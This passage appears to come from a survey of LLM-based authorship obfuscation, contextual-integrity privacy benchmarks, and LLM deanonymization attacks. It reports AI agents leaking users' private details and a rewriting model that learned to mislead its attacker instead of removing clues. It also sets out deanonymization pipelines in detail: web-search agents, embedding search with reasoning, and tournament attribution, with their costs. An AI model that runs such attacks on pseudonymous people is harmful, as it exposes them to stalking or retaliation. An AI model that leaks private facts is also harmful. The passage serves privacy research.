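*JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites text with GPT2-XL, an older model small enough to run locally. It picks out a sentence's keywords, generates many varied sentences that contain them, and filters the results for grammar and agreement with the original. None of these steps tests the rewrites on an attacker. On 49 passages by ten authors, the method reduced one classifier's accuracy by 0.44, but a second classifier did slightly better on the disguised passages than on the originals.

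Rewrites that kept the keywords sometimes changed the meaning. One writer warned that an ex with a grudge can do a lot of damage in a short time. In the rewrite, someone else had damaged the ex's life, and the ex was "short sighted".

*StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) rewrites text to reduce the habits that make its author stand out. It scores each author on seven aspects of style, including sentence length, formality, sarcasm and the use of function words. It then finds the aspects on which the author differs most from the average of the candidates and brings those closer to the average. It does this with small modules added to Llama 3 8B, each trained to push one aspect in one direction. The table shows the relative drop in a classifier's accuracy for the best version of StyleRemix and for a much larger model that the team simply asked to rewrite the text.

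| Type of text | StyleRemix | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential speeches | 41.2% | 16.8% |
| Novels | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| Blogs | 42.0% | 18.9% |
| Scholarly passages | 11.5% | 2.5% |

StyleRemix reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from about 94% to about 55%, a relative drop of 41.2%. Random guessing among the three presidents would get 33%, so the rewritten text still contained some evidence of who wrote it. JAMDEC produced a larger drop on the blogs, 56.4%, but preserved much less of their content.

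*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking a model to hide the author worked well for some writers and poorly for others, so average results can overstate the protection some writers get. Targeting each writer's most distinctive habits reduced the gap. The rewriting may also be partly reversible. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) tested models that hide a writer's style against models that imitate it. The hiding models usually won, but over repeated cycles the imitating models gradually restored parts of the original style.

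### Could uniform prose protect everyone?

Many people who use chatbots to polish their writing aren't trying to hide who wrote it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish Reddit stories and computer science abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning stayed close to the original, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. Sourati and colleagues regard this as a loss, partly because the way people write can reveal depression or suicidal thoughts. An anonymous writer might see it as protection, since style couldn't identify anyone if everyone wrote alike.

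The effect is too small to hide an author. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, by only 29%, and a 21% cut reduces it by 11%. Attribution also depends on relative differences. Burrows's Delta divides each word's rate by its standard deviation, so its z-scores and best guess would not change if polishing pulled every writer towards the average in the same proportion. Polishing protects writers only if it reduces the differences between them more than it reduces the variation within each writer's own work. Sourati and colleagues measured overall complexity, which doesn't show whether this happens for the hundreds of habits a classifier may use.

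Polishing text with a chatbot would also protect an author less if few other people did it, because a single polished post stands out on a forum full of typos. An attacker who suspects polishing can run every candidate's known writing through the same chatbot before comparing, as earlier attackers did with style transfer. Desai and colleagues later tested whether paraphrasing stops newer models from identifying an author.

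### Why a stronger attacker may still succeed

An attacker model can fail because the clue is gone or because it missed the clue, and its accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Staab and colleagues had several models attack texts that GPT-4 had rewritten. The weaker ones, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, clearly underestimated how much the texts still revealed. Even GPT-4 overrated its own rewrites by about 4% in the fifth round, compared with other strong models. Any loop that uses one model to both rewrite and attack has this weakness, because the anonymizer receives no feedback on clues that the attacker overlooks.

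Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh showed how training can make this worse. In one version of GRASP, they penalized a rewrite only when the attacker guessed correctly. The rewriting model learned to keep the clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker. On the harder comments, the stronger GLM-5 could still interpret many of the reworded clues, and it inferred 43.0% of the facts. When the researchers penalized rewrites for any confident guess, right or wrong, the rewriting model had to remove the clue, and GLM-5's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

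In the nurse's post, changing "tram" to "streetcar" might lead a weak attacker to guess an American city. A stronger attacker could ignore the word and look up which cities held a marathon that day. Deleting the journey from the post would stop both from using it, but either might still work out the city from something else the nurse wrote.

The writer also has to decide how to alter the text before posting it, while an attacker can save the post and try again with every new model. Text that hid its author from GPT-4 in 2024 can now be tested against the models of late 2026. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn users not to rely on their program to guarantee anonymity, particularly when the stakes are high.

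## 2023 to 2026: testing and training models on contextual integrity

Rewriting a post protects its author only if the author thinks to do it in time. A model could also protect people by withholding details that don't belong in a conversation. To test whether models do this, many researchers have used Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity as the standard for what belongs. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its subject, sender, recipient, type and transmission principle.

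### What models say and what they do

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced a benchmark called ConfAIde, with four tiers of increasing difficulty:

1. The model rates how sensitive a type of information is, such as health records.
2. The question also names who would receive the information and what they would use it for.
3. One person has confided a secret to another, so the model has to keep track of who knows what.
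4. The model summarizes a meeting and lists action items, with several people and several kinds of information involved.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between GPT-4's privacy judgements and people's fell from 0.8 in the first tier to 0.1 in the third (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). GPT-4 also revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time.

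PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models that answer privacy questions well also protect privacy when they act. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that it has 493 scenarios, each starting from values for the five parameters. Shao and colleagues expanded each set of values into a short story, then into a record of an AI agent working with tools such as email. A model might answer correctly that an employee's job interview shouldn't be shared with their manager, then mention it when drafting a reply to that manager. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models often behaved differently as agents than when answering questions, and leaked private information in over 25% of interactions.

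PrivacyLens's recorded scenarios probably understate how often agents leak information. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a version of the test in which agents use working email and document tools. In tasks with two tools, OpenAI's o3 leaked information 17.4% of the time in the recorded scenarios and 24.3% in the live ones.

CI-Bench, by Zhao Cheng and colleagues (2024), is much larger, with 44,000 synthetic dialogues. It separately scores whether a model understands the context, identifies the relevant norm and judges the flow correctly. According to *IDP-Bench*, models could understand a context but struggled when a conversation covered several topics or moved between contexts.

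### Assistants that remember

An assistant that remembers its user has more personal information it could leak. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models the life histories of ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each. They then had the models write messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan. A fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it in any of five attempts at any task where it was inappropriate.

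GPT-4o leaked the fewest facts, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary ones. GPT-5 leaked 25.1% and included 56.6%, while Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it inappropriately even once, so GPT-5's 25.1% is not the share of its messages that leaked something. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40.

The models usually chose the right subject but not the right details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. One message to a company's benefits coordinator included a divorce case number. Stricter privacy instructions reduced the leaks, but GPT-5 also left out necessary facts.

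*HEAMS* (November 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, shows that the problem persists. It covers 729 tasks and compares different ways of giving an assistant its memories.

| Memory setup | Inappropriate details leaked | Helpful replies | Helpful replies with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 34% | 33% |
| All memories in the prompt | 51% | 95% | 29% |
| MilaMem, a memory system | 35% | 75% | 31% |
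| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 17% | 70% | 46% |

An assistant with no memory gave helpful replies without a leak more often than one that could see all its memories. An assistant that recalled only some of them did better than either, but still succeeded less than half the time. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that to truly apply contextual integrity, a system would also have to store the context in which it learned each fact and check whether a later use suited that context. Many systems retrieve memories only because they are related to the topic, so they could bring up a user's divorce in a conversation about employee benefits.

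### Checking each flow before sharing

One remedy is to have the assistant examine each flow before it sends anything. *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* applied this to filling in forms. The assistant first writes an "information flow card" that names the people involved, the type of data and the purpose, then decides whether to share each item. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker does something similar for agents in a single prompt:

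1. It lists the flows the message would create, with all five parameters for each.
2. It labels each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason.
3. It applies any extra rules, such as keeping phone numbers private.
4. The agent writes the message without the withheld details.

In one example, an agent sending a job application is allowed to share the applicant's résumé but not their Social Security number. PrivacyChecker, which needs no retraining, reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%. In tests with live tools, it reduced o3's leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% on two-tool tasks, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% on three-tool tasks.

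### Rewarding discretion

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to judge which personal details to share. They first prompted the model to consider whether sharing each detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score.

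Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), explains how the team made the training data:

1. A program picked a setting such as email, a domain such as healthcare, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
2. GPT-4 turned each combination into several short scenarios, with a task, the people involved, and lists of required and restricted information.
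3. GPT-4 then invented the names, details and conversation, and marked keywords that would reveal whether a reply contained each detail. The model in training saw all the details mixed together, without these marks.

This produced 729 examples, of which 590 were for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for the final test. The reward for a reply is:

R = (required keywords included / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords included / all restricted keywords)

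A reply in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose the task is to book a venue. The required keywords are the user's name, the date and the number of guests, and the restricted ones are a medical condition and a debt. A message with all three required details and the medical condition scores 3/3 − 1/2 = 0.5. A message with only the name and date scores 2/3, or about 0.67. A message with all five details scores 0, as does one with none, so the model must be selective to score above 0. During training, the model writes several replies to the same task, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

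The table gives results on the 73 test examples for four small open models.

| Model | No restricted details, before | After | All required and no restricted details, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.8% | 89.1% | 24.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 79.7% | 38.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9% | 75.0% | 29.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6% | 78.1% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

These are large gains, but GPT-4 wrote the test examples in the same way as the training examples. PrivacyLens is a better check because its scenarios are longer and involve tools. Training reduced leakage on PrivacyLens by about a third for Mistral and both Qwen models, to between 31% and 34%. Mistral and the smaller Qwen model became slightly more helpful, while the larger Qwen model's helpfulness fell from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3. The prompt alone had cut Mistral's helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17. Llama's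 leakage stayed at about 18%, partly because it was often too unhelpful to leak much. Among its helpful replies, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

*It Takes Two* (2026) uses one training signal for including the information a task needs and a separate one for withholding the rest. This method outperformed the kind of reinforcement learning that Lan and colleagues used. Such gains may be fragile, because *Privacy Collapse* found that further training for harmless purposes can break a model's contextual privacy. A company that adapts a model for its own use could therefore unknowingly cause it to reveal information it would previously have withheld.

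### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have borrowed the theory's vocabulary and left out much of its substance. They judged nine works, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench, against four requirements:

- **Appropriate flow:** Only CI-Bench treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others reduced it to something narrower, such as secrecy, legal compliance or sharing as little as possible.
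- **Norms:** None of the nine used real social norms. They relied on substitutes such as laws or survey answers.
- **Parameters:** Seven specified all five.
- **Legitimacy:** None evaluated whether the norms were themselves justified, which is the purpose of Nissenbaum's three-layer evaluation.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that laws are a poor substitute for norms, because taking a stranger's photograph on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Surveys record individual preferences, but a norm such as disease reporting can be justified even if patients dislike it. They also found that none of the nine works tested whether rewording a question or reordering the answer options changed a model's judgement, although language models are known to be sensitive to both.

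Lan replies briefly in the dissertation that even systems that follow the theory only partially can be more trustworthy in practice, and that developers can replace the lists of required and restricted details as norms change. This is a reasonable defence of the method's usefulness, but someone still has to decide what goes on the lists. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want experts from different fields to deliberate about this. They also accept that the existing work has value if researchers describe it as inspired by the theory.

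This criticism matters much more where no settled norm exists, as is often the case with inference, than it does for the clearest failures. A divorce case number should stay out of a message about employee benefits, and recognizing that doesn't require a three-layer evaluation.

### Whose norms, and how much agreement

The benchmarks took their norms from different sources. ConfAIde used survey answers, and CI-Bench had some of its authors label its scenarios. PrivacyLens combined laws, crowd workers' answers and earlier research. Lan and colleagues relied on GPT-4. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes two benchmarks that rely on law: GoldCoin, which generates cases from US health privacy rules, and PrivaCI-Bench, which uses real court decisions. A court ruling carries more authority than a model's output, but courts have rarely addressed questions such as what people should share on a nurses'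 forum. *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* extracts norms from novels.

Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label their data while playing three characters: one who distrusts organizations that ask for personal information, one who weighs costs against benefits, and one who is generally trusting. Each character labelled every fact ten times for every task, and the researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. Their averages imply that about 56 of the 147 facts per task, or 38%, got no label. The scores therefore cover only the clearest cases, as judged by one model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) says the missing labels make the benchmark hard to reproduce.

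Models can agree closely with each other. The model judges in *Say Something Else* (2026) scored 0.824 on one measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, and the study's scenarios followed American norms. Some disagreement also comes from vague questions rather than different values. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, by Yi, Suciu and colleagues, identifies missing context as a crucial barrier to good privacy judgements. This fits Nissenbaum and Martin's finding that people fill in missing parameters in different ways.

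### Clues in the reply

Most of these tests look for particular facts that someone gave the model. The judge in CIMemories was told to ignore anything "implied but not directly stated". *AgentCIScope* (2026) protects only a fixed list of 39 attributes, and Lan and colleagues' reward function searches for keywords. An assistant could hint at a user's diabetes by asking a hotel for a fridge to store insulin, and still pass a search for the word "diabetes".

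Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, test for this kind of leak. They created ten invented people with 27 ordinary memories each, and ten sensitive attributes: type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers add three records that point to one attribute to a person's memories.
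2. The assistant answers a routine message, such as a request for travel or dinner plans.
3. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads only the reply and makes up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.
4. The researchers repeat the test without the three records. They subtract the rate of correct guesses in this control from the rate in the main test, which removes lucky guesses and clues from the ordinary memories.

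They left out the 2 of 100 combinations in which the task required information from the sensitive records. Each assistant wrote five replies per case, and a case counted as a leak if any of the five was revealing. The table compares an ordinary prompt with one that adds an instruction not to overshare. "Stated" means the reply named the attribute, and "inferred" means one of the three guesses named it, after the subtraction.

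| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol never named an attribute, so a test for stated facts would have found no leaks. Its replies still gave the attribute away in about a quarter of cases. Typical clues were requests for low-sodium food, fully cooked food or a return before sundown on Friday. With the ordinary prompt, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high cut stated leaks from 18.1% to 4.9%, but correct first guesses of the attribute fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

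Removing the attribute's name from the records didn't solve the problem either. With the privacy prompt, the first guess was right in 20.6% of cases when the records listed only clues such as insulin supplies, and in 21.0% with the original records.

An assistant can often meet a need without explaining it, for example by asking whether a hotel room has a fridge. Huang and colleagues also suggest running replies through an anonymizer like the one Staab and colleagues built, though the anonymizer would have to preserve whatever the task requires. With the privacy prompt, every model still met all the necessary requirements in at least 90% of replies.

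The results depend on one model's guesses about invented people, and counting the worst of five replies makes the rates higher than they would be for a single message. But a real colleague may already know things about the user that make a vague clue more revealing.

### Should the model infer at all?

InferPriv gives the assistant the sensitive records and tests what other people could learn from its replies, but not whether the assistant should infer a private fact for itself. Like Nissenbaum, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats such an inference as a separate information flow, which the person "did not initiate and could not have refused". It also notes that a model may act on an attribute it never names, leaving no record to check.

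Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of the inferences. Comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was 1.74 for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82 for those rated lowest on both.

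Users rated 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate as not useful for the system to know. One user, who mainly used ChatGPT for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

Comfort also depended on the recipient, as contextual integrity predicts. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform using the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. However, the participants had chosen to join the study and were judging inferences about themselves, and most were daily users. The nurse on the forum has not agreed to let a stranger use a chatbot to infer personal facts from the posts.

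*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) comes closer to that case because it evaluates whether privacy detectors can find groups of clues that together support a sensitive inference. Such a detector could warn the nurse about the tram and the marathon before the post goes up. But none of these benchmarks gives a model the nurse's post, varies who asks for the city and why, and scores the model's decision about whether to answer. That test would need labels for when inferring a fact is appropriate, while existing datasets mostly label when passing on a fact is appropriate.

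## 2025 to early 2026: finding the person behind an account

On 4 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. A chatbot conducted the interviews and asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. Anthropic removed some identifying details before the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that language models with web search could still identify some of the scientists.

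Li first had a model pick out the interviews that discussed published work, which left 24. An AI agent then searched the web for publications matching each project and rated its confidence in every match. Seven interviews had a match with the highest rating. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches. The seventh project was probably still under review, though the agent had found other papers by an overlapping group of authors.

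The six matches represent a quarter of the 24 interviews but only 5% of all 125 scientists. Finding the publication doesn't always identify the interviewee, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Some of the matches were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Exposure could hurt these people, because some had admitted to doubts about their technical skills, criticized colleagues, or described uses of AI that a journal or university might forbid. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and that the redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. In the terms of contextual integrity,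 the dispute is about the transmission principle, which here means whether people had agreed to publication or only to anonymous publication.

*AgentDoxx* (2026), a follow-up from October, examined all 1,250 transcripts. It reports that a model named an individual in 61 cases and found only Anthropic's dataset in 60. Naming someone does not confirm that the match is correct, and repeated runs on the same transcript could produce different candidates, particularly for people with common job profiles.

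### An agent that searches the web

A guess about a truly anonymous person is hard to check, and a correct one might harm them. Lermen and colleagues therefore started mostly with people whose identities were known, then hid those identities. Their largest group was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles.

A model summarized each user's posts and left out anything that would lead a search directly to the person, such as a personal website or username. It described in general terms any projects the user had founded. It kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and even colleagues' names, because none of these identifies the user by itself. An agent then tried to find the person on the web from the summary. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

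The team ran the same kind of test on two small groups of Reddit users and on 33 of the interviewed scientists, chosen because they had talked about their past research.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking software career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
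| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

The career group was hardest to identify, probably because many of its members discussed software in general and never mentioned an employer or project. The researchers already knew the names of everyone in the table except the scientists, so a person had to judge whether each of their matches was right. The agent proposed 11 names, two of which contradicted details in the transcripts. The remaining nine are 50% more correct matches than Li found, though nobody can fully verify either count. The models' safeguards did not prevent either attack.

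### Four stages

The agent relied on commercial search engines, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of its success came from the model. It also produced a single result for each group, with no way to trade recall for precision. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that compares a target profile with a fixed candidate pool, in four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and summarizes what they reveal, such as a job, a city or a hobby, much as AutoProfiler does.
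2. Search: a program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose embeddings are most similar to the target's.
3. Reason: a model reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match.
4. Calibrate: the attack scores its confidence in each match and keeps only those above a threshold.

This order reduces the computation needed. Comparing embeddings takes so little that it can be done for tens of thousands of candidates, but having a model reason at length is practical for only a few. Because of the extract stage, the attack does not need data already arranged in columns, as the one on Netflix did.

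### From a real name to a hidden account

In the first test, the attacker knows who someone is and wants to find their pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. The test took 987 people with LinkedIn profiles and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. These people had also linked their accounts themselves, and a model removed the direct identifiers. For each person, the search stage selected 100 accounts. One model then chose the most likely match, or none, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

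For comparison, the team adapted the Netflix attack. They recorded which of 332 attributes each profile contained, such as programming languages, employers and cities, and scored each pair of profiles as follows:

similarity = total weight of shared attributes / total weight of attributes in either profile

As in the original attack, rarer attributes carry more weight.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
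|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reason, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reason, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack found the accounts of about 445 people and made about four mistakes. Search alone did much worse at that precision because it finds similar people but doesn't reliably identify when the closest match is correct. Extra reasoning effort made a clear difference only at the strictest setting.

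The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it looks because, with so few mistakes allowed, one or two more confident errors can change it greatly. Lermen and colleagues' separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% at the same precision with the full pool.

The older method's 0.1% also exaggerates the contrast with earlier techniques. The Netflix attack was not designed for career histories, and the comparison included no stylometry. In the 2012 study of 100,000 blogs, writing style alone gave about 10% recall at over 80% precision. Matching posts from the same blog was an easier test in one respect, but the result shows that not all earlier methods scored close to zero.

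### Matching people by the films they discuss

The second test is closer to the original Netflix attack. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted during 2024 in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror films. They treated each person's posts in the main forum as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another, then tried to match the two. The attack could use only what people wrote about films. A model turned the posts into short reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating. It usually had to guess the rating from the tone.

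An invented example in the paper shows why the text helps. The target rates a film 7 out of 10 and loves one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate rates the film 8 and another rates it 6, so their ratings are equally close to the target's, but the second candidate also praises that actor in the rooftop scene.

| Films mentioned in both accounts | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
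|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Most of these users were therefore hard to find. The team had also left out everyone whose two accounts had no film in common, who would have been impossible to match this way. Eight ratings, even with some errors, had been enough to single out nearly any Netflix record, but in those simulations the attacker's clues came from the record itself. Here the two accounts contained different posts, and at 90% precision the attack missed about half of the people who discussed ten or more films in both.

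### Old accounts and new ones

The third test simulates someone who abandons an account and later opens another. The researchers chose Reddit users with at least three years of activity and 200 comments, and split each person's history in two. They discarded a year of comments around the split so that the halves would not cover the same events. They then used the attack to try to match 5,000 of the earlier halves to a pool of 10,000 later ones.

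For this test, the extract stage looked for lasting traits. A made-up profile in the paper describes a paediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons, brews mead and plays the mandolin. Probably only one person has all of these traits, though many people have each one.

Search ranked the right account first for about 60% of targets and somewhere in the top 15 for about 80%. A model then chose among those 15, so the attack as a whole could not find more than about 80%. To decide which choices to trust, a smaller model looked at two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. The program turned these results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each match a strength s and assumes that match A beats match B with this probability:

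s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A match three times as strong as another should win three out of four comparisons against it. After 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each, the attack kept the matches with the highest ratings.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search only | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reason | 47.8% | 20.3% |
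| Search, reason and sorting by comparison | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Sorting helped more than the reason stage did, but only an attacker with many targets can use it, because it compares matches with one another. It made the film results worse, cutting recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%, possibly because the model that sorted those matches was much weaker than the one that had already scored them.

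The paper's abstract gives a best result of 68% recall at 90% precision without saying which test produced it. The figure fits the LinkedIn test with the pool cut to 1,000 candidates, where recall was 68.3%. With all 89,000 candidates, recall was about 55%. Two quite different tests happened to give similar results, 67.3% for the split Reddit accounts and 67% for the web agent. Only the web agent started with an unnamed profile and produced a name. The Reddit test linked two halves of one account, and linking real accounts this way might still not reveal whose they are.

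### When most targets have no match

All the results so far assume that every target is in the pool. A real attacker searching LinkedIn for the owner of a forum account can't know whether the owner has a LinkedIn profile. Lermen and colleagues worked out how precision depends on π, the share of targets who have a match.

Suppose M targets have a match and N do not, so that π = M / (M + N). The attack makes three kinds of guess:

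- TP correct guesses
- FP₁ wrong guesses about people who do have a match
- FP₂ guesses about people who have none, all of which are wrong

In these terms:

precision = TP / (TP + FP₁ + FP₂)

Now define three rates. Recall is R = TP / M. The false-match rate is F = FP₁ / M, and the false-alarm rate is A = FP₂ / N. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by M + N turns TP into πR, FP₁ into πF and FP₂ into (1 − π)A:

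precision = πR / (πR + πF + (1 − π)A)

R and F depend only on people who have a match, and A depends only on people who don't, so researchers can measure the three rates once and then calculate precision for any value of π.

Suppose an attack with a recall of 0.5, a false-match rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 tries to identify 10,000 people.

| | Everyone has a match | One in a hundred has a match |
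|---|---|---|
| People with a match | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct guesses | 5,000 | 50 |
| Wrong guesses about people with a match | 500 | 5 |
| False alarms about people with no match | 0 | 99 |
| Precision | 5,000 / 5,500 = 91% | 50 / 154 = 32% |

The attack is equally good in both columns, but in the second its matches are wrong about twice as often as they are right. Anyone who acts on a match, such as an employer looking for the source of a leak, needs a rough estimate of π before trusting it.

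An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that, on the split Reddit accounts, a version of the attack without sorting still found at least 9% of the findable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to establish this. By the formula, the result requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and they measured false alarms on only 5,000 people. They must have found none, because a single false alarm would have cut the precision to about 4%. Zero in 5,000 is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,700, at which nearly all the guesses would be wrong. The researchers note that the estimate varies widely when matches are rare.

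### How far the results apply to ordinary accounts

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because an attack that abstains when the evidence is weak should not make more mistakes about these users. Even if that is true, lower recall would reduce precision. If recall in the example above fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 91% to 67%, even if everyone had a match.

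The split accounts avoid the problem of relying on people who link their own accounts, but both halves were written on the same site under the same name. A person who opens a second account to discuss a divorce or an illness may write about quite different things there.

The figures for whole platforms are projections. In the LinkedIn test, the researchers measured recall at 90% precision for six pool sizes from 10 to 89,000 and fitted a straight line:

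recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

The identification rate falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the candidate pool. At that pace, it would be 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. For the split Reddit accounts, a line fitted to results from only three pool sizes projects about 35% for a million candidates, an estimate the researchers call coarse. The decline was gradual over the range they tested, but it may not stay gradual in larger pools.

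Having seen some of the posts in training might also have helped the models. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have seen Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. But they point out that more reasoning effort improved the results, which memorization alone would not explain. Memorized posts would help an attacker too, so memorization matters mostly for predicting results on sites that models have not seen.

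The paper concludes that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online". Its results don't support so broad a claim, since the agent missed three quarters of the career-advice users and the film attack missed nearly everyone who shared a single title. The evidence about cost is stronger. An investigator could always have found many of these people, but at a few dollars each, an attacker no longer has to choose targets carefully. In a plain-language summary, Lermen and colleagues urge platforms to restrict bulk access to posts. They also suggest that users ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are, because if so, a model probably can too.

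### A tournament for anonymous reviews

Scientific journals and conferences often hide reviewers' names so that they can criticize a paper freely. An attacker usually has no signed reviews to compare with an anonymous one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, therefore looked for other anonymous reviews by the same person. Their method, DAS, which they presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, is a knockout tournament:

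1. A program compares embeddings and keeps the 2,000 reviews most similar to the target.
2. It shuffles them into groups of ten. A language model picks the two in each group that most likely share the target's author, and the other eight drop out.
3. The survivors form new groups until no more than 20 remain. The field shrinks from 2,000 to 400, then 80, then 16.
4. Reviews earn points for surviving, and later rounds count for more. Coming first in a group is worth 2 points in the first round, 10 in the second and 50 in the third.
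5. The tournament runs five times with new groups, and the total points decide the final ranking.

Repeating the tournament keeps one bad decision by the model from permanently eliminating the right review. Each run took two to three minutes and cost about a dollar.

The reviews came from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes reviews without the reviewers' names and had 75,501 of them in 2025 alone. Only the reviewers knew who had written each one, so nine volunteers tried the system on 25 of their own reviews. The top five results included another review by the same person in 28% of cases, and the top 20 did in 44%. Random guessing would have succeeded in 0.03% and 0.13% of cases.

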